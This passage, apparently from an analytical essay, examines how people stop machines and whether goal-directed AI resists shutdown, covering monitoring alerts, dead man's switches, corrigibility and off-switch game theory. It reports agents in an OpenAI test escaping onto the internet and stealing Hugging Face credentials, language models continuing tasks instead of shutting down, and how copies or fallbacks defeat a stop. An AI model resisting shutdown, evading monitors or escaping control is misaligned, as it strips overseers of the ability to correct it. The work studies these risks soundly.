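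Uncertainty raises the threshold further. Hardly anyone can tell a 0.2% chance of disaster from a 2% chance, so people tend to ask whether something is probably wrong, and the answer is usually no. They also wait in the hope of learning more, which can be sensible but may let the damage grow. Suppose Knight could have settled the matter with five more minutes of diagnosis. If waiting would have cost about $50 million with a real fault, and a needless disconnection would have cost $2 million, then waiting was worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault was below about 4%. With billions of dollars in unexplained shares piling up, the chance was surely much higher.

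These calculations show why a reasonable person might hesitate, but they don't show that fear of blame was the reason in either case. The SEC's order does not say whether Knight's staff were afraid of anything, and OpenAI does not explain the advice its staff gave on 27 June. An innocent explanation is also possible, because people expect to see suspicious activity in a test of hacking skills.

The formula has a weakness when *L* is enormous. If the possible loss is a trillion dollars and a stop still costs $2 million, the threshold falls to one in 500,000. Almost any oddity would then justify a stop, and the machine would hardly ever run. Anyone who accepts the formula has to count the cost of all those stops, including the good the machine would have done, and has to estimate probabilities too small to estimate well. Making each stop cheaper is usually more practical. A pause that keeps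 the machine's work intact costs less than a shutdown that destroys it, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

Companies can also require staff to justify continuing an activity rather than stopping it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who are unsure are therefore expected to stop, and someone who pauses a test needlessly has still followed the rule. This should bring their threshold for stopping closer to the company's.

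Whether half an hour is short enough depends on when the alert comes. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, for a total of up to an hour. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 4:38 a.m. UTC on 11 July, and within 26 minutes they had shared the stolen credentials among themselves. An alert at 4:38 would have been too late to prevent the sharing. But the agents had reached the public internet about 76 hours earlier, and an alert then would have left plenty of time to stop them.

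OpenAI says its present monitoring, which covers the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and a system that catches the last attack in hindsight may do worse on the next one.

### Automatic trips

An *automatic trip* stops a machine when a measured quantity crosses a limit a person set in advance. It removes the time needed to decide, and reduces the time needed to detect the problem and act on it to what the sensor and the switch require. Salem's reactor had one. One of Knight's trading groups also had one, which shut down certain strategies when they exceeded a loss limit, but Knight had not put one on the program that failed.

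The SEC pointed out that a simple check was missing, a comparison of the orders entering the program with the orders leaving it. A trip based on this comparison would have worked without anyone knowing about old functions or missed servers, because 212 orders going in and thousands coming out is enough to show that something is wrong.

Trips built around known causes can miss failures that arise in other ways. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. The firm responded by changing that system and adding an item to a checklist, but these measures could not have helped with its loss in August 2012. A limit on the whole firm's exposure, wired to cut off new orders, might have reduced both losses, because it would have measured the harm regardless of its cause.

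A trip's usefulness depends on what it measures. Money and pressure are easy to measure, but nobody has a gauge for whether an agent is doing something its owners would not want. The alert on 27 June was a measurable sign, and if OpenAI had connected it to a trip, the test would have stopped two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The same trip might also have stopped many harmless tests, and staff would then have had a reason to disconnect it.

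Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose also applies to trips, which are very small machines with very simple purposes. Knight wanted to avoid ruin, and a $2 million limit on one account is only what Wiener called "a colorful imitation" of that purpose. A trip enforcing that limit would have cut off the faulty program almost at once, but on a busy day it might also have cut off one that was working properly.

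### Dead man's switches

An automatic trip lets a machine run until a sign of danger appears, whereas a dead man's switch, like the foot switch on the repaired Therac-25, lets it run only while a person keeps signalling. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, an online essay, proposes dead man's switches for AI systems. In the simplest version, the electricity for a group of AI chips flows through a switch with a mechanical timer. If no human operator resets the timer, the switch cuts the power.

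A dead man's switch stops the machine when its operators are silent, whether they are ill, locked out or unable to reach one another, so nobody has to detect a problem. This is safe only if stopping is safe. The same principle can also trigger a dangerous action. The essay's best-known example is the Soviet "dead hand", which was meant to ensure a nuclear counter-attack if the country's leaders were dead, so silence from the people in charge could lead to a launch.

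How quickly the machine stops depends on how often somebody must reset the switch. If the interval is *T* and people lose control at a random moment within it, the machine keeps running for *T*/2 on average, and for almost *T* at worst. The essay suggests a week as an example, so the machine would run for an average of three and a half days after people lost control. The attack on Hugging Face took less than three days. An interval of ten minutes would be much safer, but somebody would have to reset the switch 144 times a day.

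Frequent resets soon become a habit. An employee who has pressed the same button thousands of times without incident may stop checking anything first, or may write a short program to press it, in which case the resets are evidence only that the program is running.

The deeper limitation is that a dead man's switch responds to people's absence, and people who are present but don't know about a danger will keep signalling that all is well. Knight's staff were at their desks for all 45 minutes. If they had needed to press a button every five minutes to keep trading, they might well have pressed it while they looked for the fault. OpenAI's staff considered the agents' behaviour on 27 June and advised that the test could go on, so they would presumably have reset a timer as well.

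A dead man's switch therefore works best as a supplement to an alarm. OpenAI is developing a system that would call staff when an alarm sounds and automatically end the test if they do not respond within a short time. The alarm supplies information that a plain timer lacks, but the timer starts only if the alarm sounds.

*Dead-switches as AI safety tools* does not weigh the drawbacks of such switches against their benefits, and it concedes that a superintelligent system could get around any of them. The essay is about the earlier, less capable predecessors of such a system, and the idea is reasonable for those. One reader objected that whoever controls the switch could use it for blackmail. For an operator with a ten-minute timer, the more ordinary worry is what would be lost if the machine stopped because of a missed reset.

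### What remains of human final control

Trips and dead man's switches stop a machine faster because someone has already decided when it should stop. That person sets the limit or the interval, perhaps years in advance, and the person in the room may have no say.

Setting a limit in advance is in some ways an improvement. The person who sets it can work out *C*/*L* without a deadline and can ask for advice. She is also less likely to be blamed for any particular needless stop. But she does not know what the person in the room will know. Knight's old function was harmless when the firm stopped using it in 2003, and became dangerous because of changes made around it in 2005 and 2012. A limit can go out of date in the same way, and the person who set it may have left the company by then.

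A trip is compatible with human final control as long as it can only add stops. An operator who sees a danger the trip has missed must still be able to stop the machine herself, and the machine must not be able to change the trip's limit.

A harder question is whether the operator should be able to cancel an automatic stop. If she can, she can use what she knows about the situation, but fear of blame and the hope that five more minutes will settle the matter can also sway her. If she can't, a badly chosen limit may stop a machine that people urgently need. The answer should depend on whether a needless stop or a wrongly cancelled one would do more harm. For a trading program, a needless stop costs money, so a stop that nobody can cancel on the spot is probably right. The same rule would be reckless for a ventilator, because a needless stop could kill the patient.

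In either case, people still decide when to restart the machine, and they usually have more time to decide this than to decide when to stop it. They don't always use that time well. After OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, its engineers rebuilt it and blocked the route that the agents had used. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet by another route just after midnight on 8 July, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

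## Whether a machine with goals will leave its off switch alone

Knight Capital's program lost the firm a large amount of money, but it did nothing to stop anyone from disconnecting it. A more capable machine might resist being disconnected even if, as Arthur Samuel claimed, machines have no will of their own, because having a goal may be enough to make it resist.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

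The standard version of this argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008). It imagines a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. Its programmers gave it no fear of death, but it can't win games while it is off. If it can foresee that someone is about to switch it off, and can prevent this, it will win more games by doing so. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he added that the robot would try to copy itself onto other machines. The robot "prefers" to stay on only in the sense that its program ranks that outcome higher and chooses its actions accordingly.

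Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if it doesn't. A step that lowers the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point is then worth 10 games on average, and the robot will take it if it costs fewer than 10 games' worth of playing time. More generally, let *V*₁ be how well the machine expects its goal to fare if it stays on, *V*₀ how well if it goes off, *d* the amount by which some step lowers the chance of a shutdown, and *k* what the step costs. The step pays when

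*d*(*V*₁ − *V*₀) > *k*.

Chess matters here only because it determines the two values. The same argument applies to a machine that sorts parcels or proves theorems, provided that the machine achieves more when it is on. The argument does not apply to a machine that has finished its only task, or to one too simple to notice that it could interfere with its off switch. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, so his argument leaves room for a designer to counteract them.

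Some researchers have tried to make "almost any goal" precise by counting goals. Suppose a machine can settle into any one of ten lasting states, one of which is being off, and has a goal that ranks being off highest. Swapping the value of being off with that of each other state in turn gives nine more goals, none of which ranks being off highest. If all ten goals are equally likely, the machine has a one in ten chance of preferring to be off. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár used a more careful argument of this kind about goals that a machine might learn in training and then apply in new situations.

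Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training does not choose goals at random. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even without training on albino snakes. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), we can infer little about what a machine will do with the values it has from what would happen under most rearrangements of those values.

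Thorstad also points out that a machine may have several goals at once, and respecting people's wishes may be one of them. Staying on against its owner's orders would then serve some goals and frustrate others. This fits the formula, since disobedience would lower *V*₁. But it means that other reasons may outweigh the reason to resist that Omohundro identifies. How often they do depends on which goals machines acquire.

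### Why an isolated switch leaves the reason in place

Physical isolation removes one way the machine could prevent a stop. It does not change *V*₁ or *V*₀, so the machine has just as much to gain from preventing a stop in any remaining way.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The threat gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it does not make the AI behave.

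The person may be the easiest of the three. An owner who relies on the machine's reports, as Wiener's Roman relied on his clever slave's advice, may never see a reason to use a working switch. The machine could cause this just by leaving something out of a report, without touching the control channel or even lying.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that penalising the machine for deceiving people or blocking the switch mostly encourages it to search for ways of influencing people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this remedy to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They think it is a mistake to build a machine that conducts such a search, even if the search is likely to fail.

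Soares and colleagues would prefer to remove a machine's reason to resist correction or shutdown. *Corrigibility* is a machine's disposition to accept both from the people responsible for it. On their account, a corrigible machine must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. When it changes itself or builds other machines, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it.

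Removing a machine's reason to disable its off switch is clearly better than blocking the action, if somebody knows how to remove it. But people can do both. A bank tries to hire honest cashiers and still counts the money in the till, even though counting doesn't make anyone honest.

### The off-switch game

One proposal for removing the reason relies on the machine's uncertainty about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering some action and can do one of three things:

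- It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge, for example by disabling its off switch.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can defer, by telling the person what it proposes and letting her either allow the action or switch the robot off.

Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, which she knows. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it has only probabilities for the possible values of *U*. Acting is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* weighted by those probabilities. Switching off is worth 0. If the person judges perfectly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

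Suppose the robot thinks that *U* is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7,

while deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it is 90% sure that its plan is good. The average difference is 2 because the person prevents a loss of 20 one time in ten. If the person judges perfectly, deferring is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

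The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about *U*. Suppose she presses the switch at random, regardless of *U*, and lets the robot act with a fixed probability *p*. Deferring is then worth 7*p*, which is never more than 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to lightning. A robot has no reason to let lightning strike it, even if it is quite unsure whether its plan is good.

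Real people fall somewhere between a perfect judge and lightning. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever value *U* has. Then deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This exceeds 7 only if *e* is less than 2/11, or about 18%. Of the 11*e*, 9*e* comes from good actions that the person stops and 2*e* from bad ones that she allows. People who guard against rare disasters ought to make many needless stops, but a robot with more information than they have will count those stops as errors, and so as reasons to bypass the people making them.

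Making the robot surer of itself has a similar effect. Keep the values of +10 and −20, but let the probability of −20 fall:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Worth of acting | Worth of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

As the robot becomes more certain, it gains less from deferring and tolerates a lower rate of human error. A completely certain robot has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think this is always bad. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off.

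But a robot that puts the chance of harm at 0.1% will bypass a person who errs 1% of the time, even if the robot's estimate is badly wrong, which is when she most needs the switch. Soares and colleagues had already raised a version of this worry. They imagined a machine that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and has no doubts about that goal, which its programmers got wrong. It might be very unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and try hard to find out, while resisting anyone who wanted it to stop drugging people.

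Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the robot can learn about *U* only from the person at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

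### When the person knows less than the machine

The original game also assumes that the person has all the information. That is generous when the machine is very capable, because it may have more sensors than its owner and work much faster. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation, but still assumes that both want the same outcome and that the person chooses rationally.

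In their main example, a person wants her assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
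|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks for permission. The person can't tell which code it has. If she runs version 1.0, allowing the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she runs version 2.0, allowing it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so the person and the assistant get 1 on average.

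The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75, which is higher than under any other plan. The best assistant for this person therefore sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same goal.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person already knows everything relevant that the machine has observed, the machine can always defer without loss. They also prove that a machine loses nothing by never deferring if it knows everything relevant that the person has observed. Between these extremes, telling the person more, or the machine less, can counterintuitively make the machine defer less often. This is because the two divide the work between them, and new information can make it best for the machine to act alone more often.

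More information never reduces what the pair can achieve together, so a person who could be sure that the assistant shared her aims should welcome its independence in the file example. But she can't be sure. If she sees only that the machine sometimes acts without asking, she can't tell whether it is loyal and better informed or disloyal.

These games also assume that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. If asking reduced it by more than 2 in the earlier example, the robot would do better to act at once, even if the human's judgment were perfect. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing, in 2022, that the main results depend on this assumption. A trading program that waited for approval of each order would rarely meet this condition.

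### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues did not assume that the machine is trying to do what people want. They supposed that its programmers have given it a first attempt at a goal, which may be wrong, together with a button for stopping it. The *shutdown problem* is the problem of designing a capable, goal-directed machine that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. They listed five requirements:

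1. The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make others press it.
4. Any machines it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The first requirement looks easy, since the programmers can give the machine a reward, *c*, for shutting down when someone presses the button. The trouble is in choosing *c*. Suppose the machine's ordinary task is worth 10 to it, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. If it leaves matters alone, it can expect

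0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*.

Now suppose the machine can divert some effort from its task to reassure its programmers, which reduces the task's value to 9 but lowers the chance of a press to 10%. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, or 8.1 + 0.1*c*, and reassuring them is the better choice if *c* is below 7.75. With the same effort, it could instead alarm them and raise the chance to 90%. Its expected value would then be 0.9 + 0.9*c*, and alarming them is the better choice if *c* is above 10.25.

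Soares and colleagues prove in general that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the machine will accept a loss to prevent the button from being pressed, and if the reward is too high, it will accept a loss to get the button pressed. They point out that the second failure can also be dangerous, because a machine that can't reach its own button might do something terrible so that somebody else will press it.

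*Utility indifference*, a method developed by Armstrong, sets the compensation *c* equal to what the machine would get if nobody pressed the button, which here is 10. The machine then expects 10 whether or not it is stopped, so any effort to influence the programmers is wasted. The compensation has to change with the machine's expectations, because a fixed reward of 10 will be far too low if the machine discovers a way to make its task worth 50.

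The main difficulty is that an indifferent machine has no reason to keep its button working. If the wire to the button comes loose, the chance of a shutdown falls, but the machine expects 10 either way, so it won't spend even a minute on repairs. It also has no reason to put buttons on the machines it builds. The definition in Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore adds that the machine should want to preserve the switch. This condition is hard to meet, and Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five of their requirements.

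*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) defends the opposite approach, giving the machine the goal of being shut down. If such a machine escaped people's control and reached its own off button, it would press the button and do no further harm. Soares and colleagues had raised the objection that such a machine might manipulate or threaten people into pressing the button, but Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious.

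Another idea is to give obedience absolute priority over the machine's other goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but can also block or cause its own shutdown. With "non-Archimedean" utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so no amount of useful work could justify evading a stop. But such a machine might abandon all its useful work for a one-in-a-billion improvement in its obedience.

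Lawyers have begun to draw conclusions from this literature. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that nothing built into a machine can guarantee it will stop, and recommends permissions and outside safeguards that don't need the machine's cooperation. The recommendation is sensible, but the premise is too strong, because the proofs show only that particular designs fail under particular assumptions. Soares and colleagues described the problem as wide open, which doesn't mean it is unsolvable.

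### Learning from interruptions

A machine may also learn to avoid being switched off through trial and error, without planning to. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that have led to higher rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and then the robot's owner shuts it down and brings it inside to protect it, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

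Whether this happens depends on how the program learns. Two well-known methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate, *Q*, of the future reward from taking each action in each situation. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken a little way towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** *r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q* among the actions available next)
- **Sarsa:** *r* + *γ* × (the *Q* of the action the program actually takes next)

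Here *r* is the reward just received and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, which earns nothing in itself. Its best next action, carrying a box, is worth 1, and standing still is worth 0. This example ignores *γ*. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, so it values going outside at 1 however often somebody interrupts the robot. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time a person forces it to stand still, so Sarsa values going outside at 0.5, less than sorting boxes.

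For this to work, the program has to treat an interruption as a change in its own behaviour, as though it had chosen to stand still. A Q-learning program that treated the rain and the shutdown as facts about the world would also learn that carrying boxes often fails. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa isn't, but a small change makes it so. When someone interrupts the program, it updates its estimates using the action it would have chosen instead of the one it was forced to take.

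For the guarantee to hold, the program must occasionally ignore the button, because a program that people always interrupt in the same place never learns what would have happened there. The chance that a press works must rise towards 1 over time, but it may rise slowly. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, with the constant in the formula set to 1, about one press in 14 would still fail after a million steps. Under another, which counts visits to each situation separately, one in 1,000 would fail after a million visits.

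*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the guarantee also applies to particular algorithms and holds only in the limit. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a program's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers often use such methods to train language models.

People don't always want a robot to act as though nobody will interrupt it. If the owner shuts it down at two o'clock every night, it would be better for the robot to expect this and not be carrying a box through a doorway at that time. Orseau and Armstrong think that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

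### Lives of different length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied what preferences a machine would need in order to leave the button alone. Thornley's first theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, concerns a machine that can make a press of the button more likely, less likely or neither. The machine's preferences are consistent in several ordinary ways. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and it cares about the results of its actions, not about whether it interfered with the button along the way.

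Under these conditions, the machine will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. The only exception under the theorem is a machine that has no preference between the two.

Thornley proposes training machines to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such a machine would prefer a short life in which it collects 4 coins to one in which it collects 3. But it would have no preference between either of these and a long life in which it collects 10.

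A lack of preference between short and long lives is more robust than utility indifference. Suppose a machine is exactly indifferent between a short life with 3 coins and a long life with 10. Since it prefers 4 coins to 3 in a short life, it must also prefer the short life with 4 coins to the long life with 10, which gives it a reason to bring about its own shutdown. A machine that lacks a preference doesn't put short and long lives on a single scale, so adding a coin to one of them doesn't make it prefer that one.

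In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues reported tests of the idea in small grid worlds, where a simulated agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. They trained agents with a reward designed to stop them from favouring any one length, and then measured two things. *Usefulness* is how close an agent comes to the best possible number of coins for whatever length its game turns out to have. *Neutrality* measures how evenly it spreads itself over the possible lengths:

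Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the chance that its game has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that brings about each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad, who reports these results, thinks the method makes agents give up too much reward. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 101, an ordinary agent takes the long game, while a perfectly neutral one averages 51 coins. The neutral agent still counts as perfectly useful because it does as well as it can in games of each length. Thorstad compares it to a man who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be better off if he doesn't pay his taxes. The man forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail, just as the neutral agent gives no weight to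 its power to lengthen the game.

The opposite worry is that a neutral agent, which takes the longer game half the time, might also block a shutdown half the time if it could do so without giving anything up. Thornley's defenders can reply that blocking a shutdown usually means giving something up. Disabling a switch leaves less time for collecting coins, which makes a life of any given length worse, so an agent that compares only lives of the same length has a reason to leave the switch alone.

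This is a good reply, but it also strengthens Thorstad's objection. Recharging a battery takes time too, and a robot that reasons this way has no reason of its own to recharge. Its owners could make recharging part of the task, but they would then have to specify which ways of staying on are acceptable, which they had hoped the machine's preferences would make unnecessary.

### From theorems to trained machines

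Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem describes the case people worry about. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat the thing than not, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather obey. A machine's preferences might likewise change when a person asks it to stop. It would learn from the request that somebody expects harm, as in the off-switch game, and if it cared about people's wishes, disobeying would itself count as a bad outcome.

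An obvious objection is that this assumes the machine cares about the right things, and people need the switch most when it doesn't. Thorstad accepts that training won't produce machines that always do what people want. But he thinks a machine would have to be far more indifferent to people than that to cause a catastrophe after they had emphatically told it not to. He is right that the theorem doesn't show training would fail that badly, but it also doesn't show that such a failure is unlikely. Someone deciding whether to install an independent breaker doesn't need proof that the machine will resist.

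The answer then depends on which dispositions training produces, and informed people disagree about that. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that machines will usually treat their goals as settled, which would remove the uncertainty that the off-switch game relies on. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued the opposite. He thinks that if training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, a roughly corrigible machine will tend to become more corrigible, because it will help people correct its remaining faults. *The Veto Variable* concedes that no result yet settles the matter.

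In tests that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026, some leading language models sometimes continued their task instead of complying with shutdown. They conclude that this resistance may be hard to eliminate in some systems. Thorstad thinks the models' instructions may simply have been unclear, since researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the three models they tried.

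## Whether switching off the machine ends the harm

Harm can continue even if a machine shuts down every time somebody asks. The harmful process may continue without the machine, or the same activity may be running on other computers. People may also depend on the machine so heavily that stopping it does serious damage, in which case they are likely to delay the shutdown or soon reverse it.

### Reactors that shut down as intended

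On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the east coast of Japan while three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running at full power. According to the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, sensors detected the shaking and triggered the protection systems, which shut down all three reactors as designed. Within about four days, most of the fuel had melted in at least one of them, and much of it had melted in the other two.

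A reactor gets its heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods stop the splitting, but the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. No switch affects this "decay heat". Yoshida (2011), in *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*, puts it at about 6.5% of operating power immediately after shutdown, a tenth of that after 8 hours and a hundredth after four months. The World Nuclear Association's *Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, an account by an industry body, gives about 1.5% of full power after an hour. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, this works out roughly as follows:

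| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat still produced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 195 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1.5% | 45 megawatts |
| 8 hours | 0.65% | 20 megawatts |
| 4 months | 0.065% | 2 megawatts |

Touran (2011) gives a similar starting figure of 6% to 7%. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives somewhat higher later values, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. On any of these estimates, a reactor still needs a great deal of cooling after it is switched off. At atmospheric pressure, 45 megawatts turns about 70 tonnes of boiling water into steam every hour.

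Most of the cooling equipment at Fukushima needed electricity. When the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, its emergency diesel generators started automatically. About 50 minutes later, a wave 14 to 15 metres high came over seawalls that could hold back only 5.5 metres, and the flood disabled 12 of the 13 generators. It also reached the batteries of units 1, 2 and 4, which failed within about 15 minutes. The operators of units 1 and 2 could then no longer read the water level or the pressure in their reactors. Before losing these readings, they had confirmed that the control rods were in and the nuclear reaction had stopped.

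Core damage began about 4 hours after the earthquake in unit 1, after 44 hours in unit 3 and after 77 hours in unit 2, according to a 2012 analysis that the World Nuclear Association reproduces. More than 100,000 people left their homes. The association reports no deaths from radiation but gives an official figure of 2,313 disaster-related deaths among evacuees.

TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, describes reactor safety as three tasks: shutting down, cooling down, and confining radioactive material. Its report *The Development of and Lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013) traces the accident to the second task, which failed mainly because the plant had lost power. The newspaper editorial of the early computer age offered pulling out the plug as the remedy for a dangerous machine, but at Fukushima the tsunami in effect did just that, and the loss of power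 caused the disaster.

Shutting down still helped a great deal. It cut the heat each reactor produced by more than 98% within an hour. Eleven reactors in the region were running when the earthquake struck, and the eight that still had power for their cooling pumps were cold within about four days. Cooling a reactor required only stopping the nuclear reaction and keeping the pumps running.

### Machines that hold a danger back

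Whether "off" is a safe state depends on whether the machine creates the danger or holds it back. A factory press is dangerous because it drives the moving parts, so the danger ends when the press loses power. Cooling pumps, ventilators and the pumps that keep mines from flooding hold back dangers that would grow if the machines were switched off.

An aircraft in flight is like the pump. If a pilot shuts down every engine of an airliner at 10 kilometres, it may glide for about 20 minutes, but only if the controls still work. An aircraft is safe when it is standing still on the ground, and it has to keep working to get there. If the autopilot malfunctions, the pilot therefore wants to disconnect it and fly by hand, which overrides one part of the machine and keeps the rest running.

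Designers can sometimes make "off" safer. Unit 1 at Fukushima had a cooling system in which steam from the reactor passed through tubes in tanks of colder water, condensed, and ran back into the reactor by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours, which gave the operators time but not a permanent safe state. The system also needed some management. After the earthquake it cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators followed their procedures and turned it off by hand, to protect the reactor vessel from the sudden change in temperature.

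The hardware that runs AI models resembles the press, since it just cools down without power, but switching off a model can still cause harm through the equipment or business it was controlling. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen card payments for fraud. When the model is off, payments either go through unchecked, which helps thieves, or don't go through at all, which leaves customers stranded at petrol stations. The bank has to choose between these, or find something better, before anyone needs the switch.

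Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the European Union's AI Act calls for mechanisms that let people safely deactivate an AI system, but they consider it debatable how well such measures work in practice. One reason for doubt in the case of the bank's model is that people can have a stop button without having agreed on what counts as deactivating the model safely.

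### Copies, hired computers and results already in use

The off-switch argument assumed one machine in a known place. A trained AI model is mainly a very large file of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how it responds to any input. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit on a pocket-sized drive and could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Cutting the power to a machine running one copy doesn't erase the file or stop the other copies.

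Suppose 100 copies are running, and the people trying to stop them have a 99% chance of finding and stopping each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they stop all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the copies are sending out junk mail, stopping 99 of them gets rid of 99% of it, but if the surviving copy can make a hundred more, stopping the others only delays the harm.

A single agent can also be spread over several companies' computers. Imagine one that buys supplies for a factory. The model runs in its developer's data centre, while a small program on a rented server repeatedly queries the model for the next step and places orders with an online marketplace. If the developer cuts off access to the model, the agent may not stop, because the factory's programmers may have set the program to switch to another developer's model whenever the first is unavailable. This is a normal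 precaution against breakdowns, but the program can't distinguish a breakdown from a deliberate stop, so the agent carries on.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. Stopping one copy of a model ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on that copy or if people can interrupt them too. They also observe that an independent substitute makes it easier to do without a stopped machine, while extra copies of a dangerous process make that process harder to stop. The factory's second model could have either effect, depending on whether the fault lies in the first model or in the buying program.

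They name six things that determine whether people can intervene in such a process:

- whether people can locate it
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether the right people have the authority to act
- whether they can isolate or interrupt its parts
- how much else depends on it
- whether there is an independent fallback

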